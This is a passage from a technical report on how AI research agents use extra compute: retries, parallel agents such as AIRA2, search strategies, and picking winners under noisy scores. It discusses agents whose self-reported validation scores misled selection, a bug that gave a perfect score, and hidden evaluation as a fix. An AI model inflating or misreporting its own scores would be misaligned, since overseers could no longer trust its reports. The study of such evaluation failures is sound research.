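- They compared the code of medal-winning submissions with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition and found no plagiarism.

These checks are reasonable, but they cover models from 2024, and a model could still recognise the data despite a new description. A plagiarism detector compares code, so it can't catch an agent that remembers which kind of model won and writes its own version. Chen and colleagues ran a similar code comparison on MARS in 2026, with the same result and the same limitation.

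Memorisation would also change the shape of the pass@k curve. If a model has memorised the winning approach to a competition, it will succeed nearly every time, so more attempts add little. This could explain some of the clustering in the 2024 results, although easy competitions would produce the same pattern.

Agents did much worse on medical-imaging tasks. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two other agents on 20 medical-imaging challenges, with models including GPT-5, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. Kenia and colleagues blame gaps in medical knowledge and engineering, so the result doesn't prove that agents memorised the Kaggle tasks. It does suggest that a medal rate on MLE-bench is a poor predictor of performance on specialised work. When the chance of success is that close to zero, eight attempts would hardly be better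 than one.

### Starting again with notes from the last attempt

An agent that fails a task could start afresh, or it could write down why it failed and read those notes before trying again. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the notes help when both methods get the same number of attempts.

The tasks come from two existing sets, MiniWoB (small jobs on web pages) and WebShop (buying a product that fits a description). The agent had up to six attempts at each task and stopped at the first success. All methods shared the same first attempt, so any difference came from what they did after a failure. The baseline tried again with no memory of earlier attempts. Reflexion added a written reflection after each failure, Dynamic Cheatsheet kept rewriting one sheet of advice, and ACE added items to a growing playbook. Bai and colleagues had to adapt the last two, which were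 designed for learning across different tasks.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Method | MiniWoB, DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | MiniWoB, GLM-4.7 FlashX | WebShop, DeepSeek V4 Flash | WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | WebShop, GLM-4.7 FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
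| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

Each of the three existing methods beat plain retry in some columns and lost to it in others. Reflexion's 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well outside the margin of error, but with GLM-4.7 FlashX, Reflexion did slightly worse than using no notes. VEX², which Bai and colleagues designed, asks the model to list several plans and divide the remaining attempts among them. It was ahead in every column, though its lead with GLM-4.7 FlashX could be chance.

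Notes can hurt because a wrong explanation of the failure steers every later attempt the same way. In a second experiment, on 134 simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, Bai and colleagues varied how often the agent saw its notes. Agents that always saw them had solved 76.1% of the tasks by the third attempt and then stopped improving. Agents that never saw them ended at 74.6%, and those that did not see them a quarter of the time reached 81.3%. The agents that always saw their notes solved 15 tasks that the agents without notes did not, but failed 13 that those agents solved.

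There is less evidence from machine learning tasks. An attempt at one lasts hours, and a failed attempt can leave behind working code as well as a lesson. Gideoni and colleagues found that showing the model earlier working programs helped on Kaggle competitions, and MARS did much worse when Chen and colleagues removed its memory of earlier solutions. In both cases, the earlier work came from the same search. An agent probably gains more from a program that already runs than from its own account of why something failed, but these studies did not compare the two directly.

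### Repeated attempts at open mathematical problems

The largest recent test of repeated attempts outside engineering uses previously unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from the hundreds of open questions Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, which checks whether the attempt succeeded.

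In the benchmark run, five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, most of them with larger budgets and some with a different agent setup. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

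Dividing the difference by three gives about $67,000 for each extra solution, compared with $10,000 for each solution in the benchmark run. A footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) makes the gap wider. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software that enforced the limit used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572 each, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. That run also solved a third problem, but the solution did not count because its $405 cost was over the limit.

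By this accounting, the first pass over the set produced three solutions at about $12,000 each. The further attempts produced two new solutions for about $183,000, or more than $90,000 each.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
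| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The successes cluster here too. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in all, or about 2% of the total, and most of the rest was spent on problems that Astra never solved. The repeats on solved problems were not all duplicates, since Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

Only one of the two late solutions clearly supports simply trying again. Problem 548 cost $363 to solve, less than was actually spent on a failed attempt in the benchmark run, so Astra might have solved it the first time with better luck. Problem 571 cost $617, more than any benchmark attempt had available. Because the budgets and the setup varied, the extra $183,000 paid for longer attempts as well as more of them.

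After 172 failures in a row, the average chance of success per attempt on the 56 remaining problems is probably below 1.7%, so Astra looks close to a plateau in this setup. However, the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least 12 of those 17 are problems that Astra had not solved in any of Epoch AI's attempts.

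## Dividing a fixed budget between more agents and longer runs

Epoch AI's extra attempts at the Erdős problems combined longer runs with more runs, so it isn't clear from them which was the better use of the money. A team with 192 GPU-hours could, for example, run one agent for eight days, eight agents for a day, or 64 agents for three hours. Meta's March 2026 system for Kaggle tasks, AIRA2, offers the most direct evidence because its designers varied the number of agents and the length of the runs separately.

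### One GPU per agent, one pool of solutions

AIRA2 normally runs eight agents, each with its own GPU, 12 processor cores and 120 GB of memory. A central program called the orchestrator keeps every finished solution and its score in a shared database. Whenever an agent becomes free, the orchestrator gives it an earlier solution to try to improve or, in 15% of cases, two to combine. The agent can explore the data, run small experiments and fix errors before it submits. The orchestrator then scores the solution on data whose labels the agents never see.

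The agents run asynchronously, like the workers in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. On compute-heavy tasks, a single agent that waits for each training run to finish may evaluate only 1 to 20 solutions a day.

The orchestrator chooses parents by rank. With n solutions in the database, it picks the solution of rank r with probability proportional to (n − r + 1)^5. When there are ten solutions, it picks the best 45% of the time and the second best 27%. When there are 100, it picks the best only about 6% of the time. The search therefore concentrates on a few solutions at first and spreads its effort as the database grows.

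### Scores with one, four and eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions (5 easy, 20 medium and 5 hard). They measured percentile rank, the agent's position among the human entrants, where 100 means first place.

| Arrangement | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
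| 4 GPUs, shared solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, shared solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

For a team with one GPU for 24 hours, adding GPUs helped more than adding time. Going from one GPU to four added 14.4 points, or about 7 per doubling, while tripling the time on one GPU added 6.7 points, or about 4 per doubling. With four GPUs, adding time helped more. Tripling the time added 5.3 points, while going to eight GPUs added only 0.6 at 24 hours. Eight GPUs had a clearer lead over four only at three hours, when there was little time to build on earlier results.

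Comparing runs at equal GPU-hours removes the advantage of having more hardware. One GPU was slightly ahead of eight at first, probably because eight agents spend their first GPU-hours writing solutions with nothing to build on. After 24 GPU-hours in total, eight GPUs scored 59.9 and one scored 56.8. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that this lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. One GPU would need four days to use 96 GPU-hours and six to use 144, but the runs they describe lasted three days, so it is unclear what those two figures compare.

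Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence. Much of that error comes from differences between competitions. Because all the arrangements were tested on the same 30 competitions, comparisons between arrangements are probably somewhat more reliable than the standard errors imply.

Longer runs helped on only some of the competitions. Between 24 and 72 hours, the eight-GPU score changed by less than a point on 13 of the 30. On some of these, the agents had already reached the top of the leaderboard, and on others they were stuck near the bottom. Six competitions gained more than 10 points each and accounted for about 70% of the average improvement. The largest gain, from 63 to 89, was in predicting how appealing people find photographs of pets. A team that could tell after a day which competitions would gain this much would do better to stop the other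 runs and give their GPUs to those competitions.

The choice of model mattered more than the extra running time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the eight-GPU system scored 81.5 after 24 hours, about 5 points more than it scored with the older model after 72 hours.

### Eight agents that share nothing

The last row of the table shows a best-of-k test. Eight agents worked on separate GPUs, and each started over after every submission with no memory of its earlier work. Here, k is the total number of solutions the eight agents finished in the time allowed, and the system kept the one with the best validation score.

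The eight agents that did not share solutions did well at first, because eight agents produce early solutions faster than one. But from 24 to 72 hours their score rose only 1.2 points, from 64.0 to 65.2, while the agents that shared solutions gained 4.2. A single agent that built on its own results scored 63.5 after 72 hours on one GPU, close to the 64.0 that the eight unshared agents reached with 192 GPU-hours.

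An invented example shows why sharing makes such a difference. Suppose a run has time for 12 rounds of changes, and each change has a fixed probability of improving its parent by one point. An agent on its own continues from its own improvements. When agents share, they all continue from the best solution found so far, so they gain one point in every round in which at least one of them succeeds. The table shows the expected points gained. The last column is a single agent that uses the same GPU-hours as the eight agents but takes eight times as long.

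| Chance that a change helps | One agent, 12 rounds | Best of eight separate agents, 12 rounds | Eight sharing agents, 12 rounds | One agent, 96 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 48.0 |

At 10%, sharing more than doubles what eight agents achieve, because every agent can build on any agent's success. The separate agents in this example keep their own progress, unlike those in AIRA2's test.

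The probability that a change helps also determines how much compute the wide search wastes. When one change in a hundred helps, eight agents that share results gain almost as much as a single agent with the same GPU-hours, in an eighth of the time. When half of all changes help, several agents usually succeed in the same round but only one success counts, so the eight agents gain a quarter as much as the single agent.

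In this example, one long chain always does best for a given number of GPU-hours. AIRA2's results do not show this pattern, perhaps because a real chain of changes can get stuck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that parallel agents avoid this by trying different changes to the same parent before anyone knows which is best.

The paper also describes a run in which a worse solution proved useful. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. One agent had the model predict a second chemical property as well, and the score fell. The next agent to work on that solution noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the allowed nine hours and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze medal. A later step borrowed a data preparation method from a much weaker solution, and the run eventually reached gold. A search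 that kept only the best solution would have discarded both weaker solutions. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### A formula for the best split

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores for one, two, four and eight agents over the full 72 hours. For N agents running for t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = a · log(ct + 1) · log(bN + 1)

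The fitted constants are a = 0.973, c = 2.631 and b = 4.854, and base-10 logarithms reproduce the scores in the table. The logarithms make each extra agent or hour add less than the one before. Because g multiplies the two terms, a short run limits what extra agents can add and a small team limits what extra hours can add. The outer fraction keeps the score below 100.

A fixed budget of C GPU-hours means that N × t = C. The product of bN and ct is then also fixed, and the two logarithms multiply to the largest value when bN equals ct. Substituting t = C/N gives the best number of agents:

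N* = √(cC / b)

Doubling the budget therefore calls for about 1.4 times as many agents, each running for about 1.4 times as long. The next table applies the formula to three budgets that the team tested with eight agents.

| GPU-hours | Best split by the formula | Predicted score at that split | Predicted score with 8 agents | Measured score with 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 agents for 6 hours | 61.0 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
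| 192 | 10 agents for 19 hours | 73.8 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 576 | 18 agents for 32 hours | 78.5 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

Two of the three recommendations, 10 and 18 agents, are more than the 8 that anyone tested. Going from 8 agents to 10 raises the predicted score by less than 0.1 points at 192 GPU-hours, and going from 8 to 18 raises it by 0.5 points at 576. Both gains are much smaller than the formula's errors at those budgets, which are about 2 points. The predicted score changes so slowly near the best split that, at 192 GPU-hours, any number of agents from 4 to 16 comes within about a point of the best.

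Judging by the measured scores, the best split uses fewer agents than the formula predicts. After 24 hours, eight agents led four by 0.6 points, while the formula predicts a lead of 4. After 72 hours, four agents scored slightly higher than eight with half the compute. If the score of four agents rose evenly with the logarithm of time between 24 and 72 hours, it would be about 74.5 after 48 hours, compared with the 71.8 that eight agents reached in 24 hours using the same 192 GPU-hours.

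The formula can't represent such a plateau, because it assumes that the score always rises with more agents and approaches 100 with enough of them. The agents' scores on some competitions show no sign of this. In the competition on moderating toxic comments, for example, they stayed near the 8th percentile from hour 3 to hour 72. The fit explains 98% of the variation in the scores, but most of that variation comes from the steep early gains, which many other curves would also match.

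The best split also depends on the model. For Gemini 3.1, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept b at its old value, since they expect it to reflect how the agents work together, and refitted the other two constants on runs with one and two agents. This predicted the eight-agent scores with a typical error of 3.6 points. With the new constants, a = 2.673 and c = 0.481, the best number of agents is about 2, 4 and 8 for the three budgets, roughly half as many as before. But the predicted score for eight agents is 62 after three hours and 87 after 72 hours, while the measured scores were 71.7 and 83.1. The fit therefore overstates how much eight agents gain from longer runs, which makes it a poor guide to how long each agent should run.

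### Parallel jobs under a single agent

AIRA2's orchestrator assigns the work, and each agent has one GPU and one solution to work on. A single agent that manages several experiments has a harder job. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this on five tasks from award-winning or highlighted 2025 conference papers. The agent receives a paper's data, baseline methods and scoring code, but not its new method, and tries to beat the baselines. Each task has several sub-tasks, for a total of 39 across the five tasks. The score is the agent's result divided by the original paper's result.

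The ordinary agent, built on GPT-5, had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model calls. It averaged 0.394 and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. A version that could launch several training jobs in the background and check on them later averaged 0.132 and completed 11.2%.

In one task, the agent started three training jobs at once and found their log files empty. It assumed the jobs had failed, cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and ended with a score of zero. In another task, it saw an error message from a crashed job but kept checking that job for 22 more messages, until the same error appeared again.

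The evidence is thin because the version with parallel jobs seems to have had one run per task, compared with three for the ordinary agent, and a missing result counted as zero. On the continual-learning task, the parallel version scored 0.660, above the ordinary agent's average of 0.403. All the jobs shared one GPU, so the test gave the agent no extra computation. The test shows that this agent was bad at supervising parallel work, which is a reason to leave the scheduling to an ordinary program, as AIRA2 does.

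Longer runs did not help either. The agent's progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and results did not improve when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10. The agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

More independent runs might not have produced many new ideas. In over 20 runs on the continual-learning task, where a model must learn new classes without forgetting old ones, every method added small trainable layers to the model and penalised changes to the weights that mattered for earlier classes. The methods had different names but were otherwise nearly the same. If AIRA2's agents that worked without sharing also kept returning to one idea, that would help to explain why they stopped improving so early.

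### Greedy climbing and broader search

An agent with a fixed number of steps still has to choose between improving its best solution and pursuing several alternatives. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six published strategies on 18 machine learning research tasks, such as defending a classifier against poisoned data. Every strategy used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and had 100 steps, each a single run of the validation script. Each strategy ran three times on each task. The score is the improvement over the baseline as a share of the range from the worst possible result to the best, with a different scale for three tasks that have no worst possible result.

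The simplest strategy, Autoresearch, is a greedy hill climber that keeps a change if the validation score rises and undoes it otherwise. It averaged 0.192. The most elaborate, a four-stage tree search from the AI Scientist-v2 that keeps a written journal of past experiments, averaged 0.193. The other four scored between 0.132 and 0.178, with a more formal tree search tied for last.

The averages are equal, but the results differ between kinds of task. Zou and colleagues estimated how dense the possible improvements were in each task by comparing the agents' gains with how far they had moved from the starting code. They then split the tasks in half and included a seventh strategy of their own.

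| Strategy | Nine tasks with frequent improvements | Nine tasks with rare improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy climber | 0.349 (1st of 7) | 0.035 (6th of 7) |
| Greedy first, then several branches | 0.345 (2nd) | 0.071 (1st) |

Tree search scored 0.067 on the tasks where improvements were rare, nearly twice the greedy climber's score. The greedy climber discards any change that doesn't help immediately, which does little harm when the next change will probably work. When improvements are rare, it may discard the start of something useful, such as the second chemical property in AIRA2's example.

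The new strategy starts with greedy hill climbing. If the score improves by less than 0.025 over 50 steps, it opens up to three branches from its best solutions, and the first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others. It had the highest average score over all 18 tasks, 0.208.

This evidence is suggestive but not independent. The researchers measured the density of improvements in the same runs they used to compare the strategies, so the split partly restates the results. They also designed the new strategy after seeing how the others did on these 18 tasks, and some of its settings use distances measured in those runs. Its lead of 0.015 is small compared with the differences between repeated runs on many tasks.

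Across the 324 runs of the six published strategies, the number of kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final improvement (0.012). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better (correlation 0.115), and so did agents whose changes stayed in fewer directions.

### Dividing one task among a team

A third way to use extra agents is to have them work together on a single answer. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures with the same maximum number of total steps, so a single agent could run for longer than each member of a team. The table compares the teams' average scores with the single agent's.

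| Task | Range across team structures |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Business tasks with office tools | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could look up regulatory filings, news and other material at the same time, but in Minecraft each step depended on the one before. A single agent could craft one kind of wall in three actions: find the recipe, place the stone and craft. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages about work that one agent could do alone.

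Extra agents also tended to lower the score when a single agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. The study's statistical model explains only 37% of the variation between configurations, so 45% is a rough guide at best. The model was better at choosing between team structures, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

These results don't transfer directly to searches such as AIRA2, because none of the six benchmarks involves a search over machine learning experiments. In the "independent" teams, which scored 35% below a single agent at web research, a final step joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. AIRA2 used a validation score to pick the best solution from agents that didn't share their work, and these agents did better than a single agent at every time limit. The lesson that carries over is that splitting a fixed number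 of steps between agents hurts when no agent has enough steps left to finish the job.

### Sharing findings without narrowing the search

AIRA2's agents share scored programs. Agents can also share explanations of what worked, but these are easier to misapply. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 in which a leader agent manages several researcher agents. Each researcher works on the whole task, but the leader assigns each one an approach and decides which findings to pass on.

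Its rules for sharing try to stop one agent's mistake from spreading. Each finding comes with its test conditions and any remaining uncertainty. The leader may send an unsolved problem to only one other researcher, so that the whole team doesn't chase the same doubtful diagnosis. It can share a solution more widely once new evidence supports it. Researchers are told to test what they receive against their own work before using it.

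On a set of GPU kernels, agents that shared findings and had specialised roles produced code that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than code from independent agents, across seven pairs of task and model. Compared with code from agents that shared findings but had no specialised roles, the reduction was 1.3% to 33.9%.

The two ranges imply that sharing alone sometimes did worse than no sharing. In the pair where the full system beat sharing alone by 33.9%, it beat the independent agents by at most 27.5%, so the code from sharing alone must have been at least 10% slower than theirs. Agents that read the same findings may all try the same approach first. In VRL-Bench, notes from failed attempts caused a similar problem, and hiding them a quarter of the time helped.

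AIRA2 avoids some of this because its agents start from different parents. That probably explains why simple sharing helped so much in AIRA2, though no one has tested its method and AREAL-RSI's on the same tasks.

### Signs that a search is too wide or too deep

The clearest sign that a run has too many agents is that half as many do as well in the same time. In AIRA2, four GPUs did as well as eight. Checking this takes half the compute of the original run. A researcher can then use the freed GPUs for another task or let the smaller team run for longer.

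If a run had time for a dozen rounds but the winning solution is only two or three changes away from a first draft, most agents worked without building on anyone's results. The team is also probably too large if a third or a half of the changes improve on their parent, because several agents are then often improving the same parent at once, and the search uses only some of those gains. Fewer agents with more rounds would use more of them. If separate agents keep submitting the same method under different names, adding more agents will help little unless somebody assigns them different starting ideas.

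A search is probably too deep when its best score has stopped improving while the agent keeps working. In ResearchGym, agents spent the later hours on retries, debugging and experiments much like earlier ones. Zou and colleagues' strategy includes two finer tests. If fewer than 2 of the last 20 steps brought an improvement and the code is still close to the starting version, the agent tries a more fundamental change. If fewer than 2 of the last 5 steps brought an improvement and the changes point in many directions, it returns to the direction that last worked. The thresholds came from 100-step runs, and longer runs would need their own thresholds.

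A researcher can also test a stalled run directly by stopping it and giving part of the remaining budget to two or three new branches, some started from older, lower-scoring solutions and at least one from scratch. If a new branch overtakes the old run in a fraction of its time, the old run had gone on too long.

A single comparison between more agents and longer runs can easily mislead if it uses only one task. When AIRA2's eight agents worked for 24 hours on a competition to detect contact between American football players, the 95% confidence interval for their score ran from the 26th percentile to the 95th.

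## Picking the winner when scores are noisy

The wide interval on the football task reflects differences between whole runs. Noisy scores also affect which candidate is selected as the winner within each run.

### How much of the lead is real

Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution with variance T, and each measurement adds a random error with variance S. The measured scores then have variance T + S. Let m_k be the expected best of k standard normal draws, which is 2.34 for 64 draws. On average, the best of k measured scores lies this far above the mean:

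apparent gain = m_k · √(T + S)

Only part of this lead is real. True quality accounts for a share T / (T + S) of the variation in the scores, so a candidate that measures 3 points above the mean is expected to be 3 · T / (T + S) points above it in truth. Multiplying the apparent gain by that share gives

true gain = m_k · T / √(T + S)

If T and S are both 1, the top-scoring of 64 candidates appears to be 3.3 above the mean but is really 1.66 above it. With error-free scores, the winner would be 2.34 above the mean. The top-scoring of 512 candidates appears to be 4.3 above the mean but is really 2.15 above it. The wider search finds a better winner, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more.

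The classifier team from the start of this report had 100 networks and a measurement error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the winner would look 0.9 points better than the average network but would actually be about 0.3 points better. The overstatement would be somewhat smaller in practice, because all the networks classify the same 5,000 photographs. An unusually easy set raises every score without changing the ranking, so S should count only the errors that differ between candidates.

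A researcher can estimate T / (T + S) by scoring a sample of candidates twice, with independent errors, and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.5 means that about half of the winner's lead will disappear on re-testing. If the correlation is near zero, as between some weight-sharing scores and full training, picking the best score is hardly better than picking at random. The correlation probably falls during an adaptive search, because candidates that descend from the same few parents differ less in quality, so T shrinks while S stays the same.

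### Measuring again or trying more

Suppose T and S are both 1, and a team has scored 64 candidates once each. It can afford 64 more evaluations.

| Use of the 64 extra evaluations | Expected true gain |
|---|---|
| None | 1.66 |
| Score 64 new candidates once each | 1.83 |
| Score each of the first 64 again | 1.91 |
| Score each of the top eight another eight times | About 2.2 |

Re-testing the top eight of the 64 candidates adds roughly three times as much as trying new candidates. The team would need more than 500 candidates to do as well with single measurements. Re-testing all 64 helps less because most of the extra evaluations go to candidates that were unlikely to be the best.

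When scores are accurate, testing new candidates is better than re-testing old ones. If S is 0.1, the first 64 candidates give a true gain of 2.23. Testing another 64 raises it to 2.47, while re-testing the first 64 cannot raise it above 2.34. Scoring every candidate twice beats doubling the number of candidates only when S is more than about 0.57 times T.

### Better solutions than the ones submitted

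In agent searches, poor final choices can lose more than a better search method gains. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) introduced AIRA-dojo, a predecessor of AIRA2, and used it to compare search methods on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions. Each agent had one GPU for 24 hours. The experiments varied the search policy, which chooses the earlier solution to work on next, and the operators, the prompts that tell the model to draft, repair or improve a solution.

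The greedy policy always improves the solution with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search adds a bonus for branches it has visited less often. The evolutionary policy keeps a population of fixed size, picks parents in proportion to their scores, and replaces the weakest solutions.

Neither of the other policies beat the greedy one with AIDE's operators. Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators, which ask for simple solutions first and show the model only the notes most relevant to its current step. Tree search with the new operators did best, raising the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%. The greedy policy reached 45.5% with the same operators, so most of the gain came from them.

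All of these agents chose their final solution by a validation score that they computed themselves. When Toledo and colleagues chose from the finished searches by test score instead, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, because the searches had already found better solutions than the ones they submitted. This gain is larger than the 8 points from the new operators and policies combined.

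With tree search or evolution, using test scores throughout the search gave no more gain than using them only for the final choice. With the greedy policy, using them only for the final choice gave more than 60% of the possible gain. A greedy search builds only on the current leader, so a wrong score also makes it build on the wrong solution.

The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because test scores also contain luck and choosing the highest one favors solutions that were lucky on the test. The same applies to a second result, a gain of about 10 points from submitting the top three solutions by validation score and counting the best of them.

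Longer runs made the problem worse. When Toledo and colleagues extended the searches to 90 hours, validation scores kept rising, but the medal rate on the test data did not. The medal rate for tree search began to decline after about 50 hours, and the rate for the greedy policy with the new operators peaked at about 53% and then declined as well.

The formula for the true gain can't produce a decline, because m_k always rises with k, so something it leaves out must have caused the decline. The agents may have gradually overfitted their solutions to the validation data. Or a few solutions may have received badly wrong scores, and one of these eventually took the lead and kept it.

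### A fixed and hidden evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed AIRA2's scoring to test these explanations. They call it Hidden Consistent Evaluation, and it works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the system splits the labelled data at random, once, and uses the same split for every solution and every run. The agents train on 80%.
2. The orchestrator scores each solution on a second part, 10% of the data, whose labels the agents can't see. The agents receive only the score, which also guides the choice of parents.
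3. The remaining 10% plays no part in the search. When the search ends, the solution with the best score on this part becomes the submission.

For comparison, they ran the system the old way, with the agents choosing their own validation data and reporting their own scores. They report that removing the hidden evaluation lowered the score by 13.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the scores in their results table differ by slightly more, 15.0 and 19.7. The version without hidden evaluation also stopped improving, scoring 56.8 at 24 hours and 56.3 at 72, while the full system rose from 71.8 to 76.0.

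At 24 hours, one GPU with the hidden evaluation did exactly as well as eight GPUs with self-reported scores, even though the hidden evaluation took a fifth of the labelled data away from training.

### Noise or memorisation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. They argue that if agents were fitting their solutions to the data that guides the search, choosing the winner by that data would give worse test results as the run went on. In AIRA2, the test results of winners chosen this way kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing by the unused 10% instead made little difference.

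This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit in 72 hours. It is weaker evidence about the older agents, because the hidden evaluation fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and used separate data for the final choice, all at once. An agent that can see the validation labels can tune its solution to them, so memorisation might have harmed the older agents and then disappeared once the labels were hidden. Fixing the split while leaving the labels visible would separate the two explanations.

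The damage from removing hidden evaluation seems to have been concentrated in runs that went badly wrong. At 24 hours, the version without it won gold in 30.7% of runs and the full system in 32.2%, although their average percentile ranks were 15 points apart. Small random errors would more likely have lowered every run's score a little. This evidence is only suggestive, because each medal rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and the agents without hidden evaluation could train on more data, which may have helped their best runs.

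The paper's example of a false score comes from a bug. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's code mixed up two label formats, and the scoring function returned a perfect error of zero for any predictions. A search that ranks solutions by this score will keep the faulty one in first place indefinitely. Calling this noise is a little misleading, because repeated measurement reduces random error, but the same code would give the same wrong score every time.

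Overfitting to a fixed evaluator happens in larger searches, such as the one that produced Lion, but AIRA2 evaluates far fewer solutions in a run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

Even with the hidden evaluation, AIRA2 finished about 4 percentile points below where it would have if it had picked the winner by test score. Part of that gap is luck on the test data, so better selection could recover only some of it.

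### Agent designs and a simple vote

The clearest example of random error comes from searches for agent scaffolds, programs that repeatedly call a language model to answer one question. A simple scaffold sends the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues tested whether automated searches could find a better one for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year.

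Researchers compared ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, a system built for designing scaffolds, with independent sampling. Each search scored its scaffolds on the 2024 questions, asking each question three times, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and could call it at most ten times per question.

The accuracy of every automated search's winner fell by more than 10% between the 2024 validation questions and the 2025 test questions. The majority votes fell by only about 5%, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder, and they beat all the searched scaffolds on the test. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the winners ten times instead of three, the winners' accuracy on the 2024 questions was also lower than the searches had reported. The difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared, and a run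 of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

Selection noise can explain why the searched scaffolds fell further than the votes. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points on the 2025 questions would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so three repetitions leave a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds were all equally good, the best score among them would be about 5 points too high. That is roughly the size of the extra fall, assuming that the 2024 questions are about as noisy as the 2025 ones.

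To fix this, they scored every scaffold with a few repetitions, then re-tested the top 20% with more. They estimate that this takes half as much evaluation as testing every scaffold thoroughly. With 50 scaffolds, for instance, three repetitions for all and ten more for the top ten come to 250 passes through the questions, compared with 500 for ten repetitions each.

They also changed the rule for choosing among the re-tested scaffolds. The new rule picks the one with the highest "probability of dominance", which is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each of its rivals. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, higher than one that always scores 20%. But it loses to the steady scaffold in 90% of runs, so the new rule picks the steady one. Somebody who will run the scaffold thousands of times may care more about the average.

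With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes no search. Since the two changes were made together, it isn't clear how much the new rule contributed beyond the extra repetitions.

For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend 95% confidence intervals and at least 300 question evaluations, which on AIME means ten repetitions of 30 questions. An interval that treats these evaluations as 300 different questions will be too narrow.

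### Faults in the evaluator

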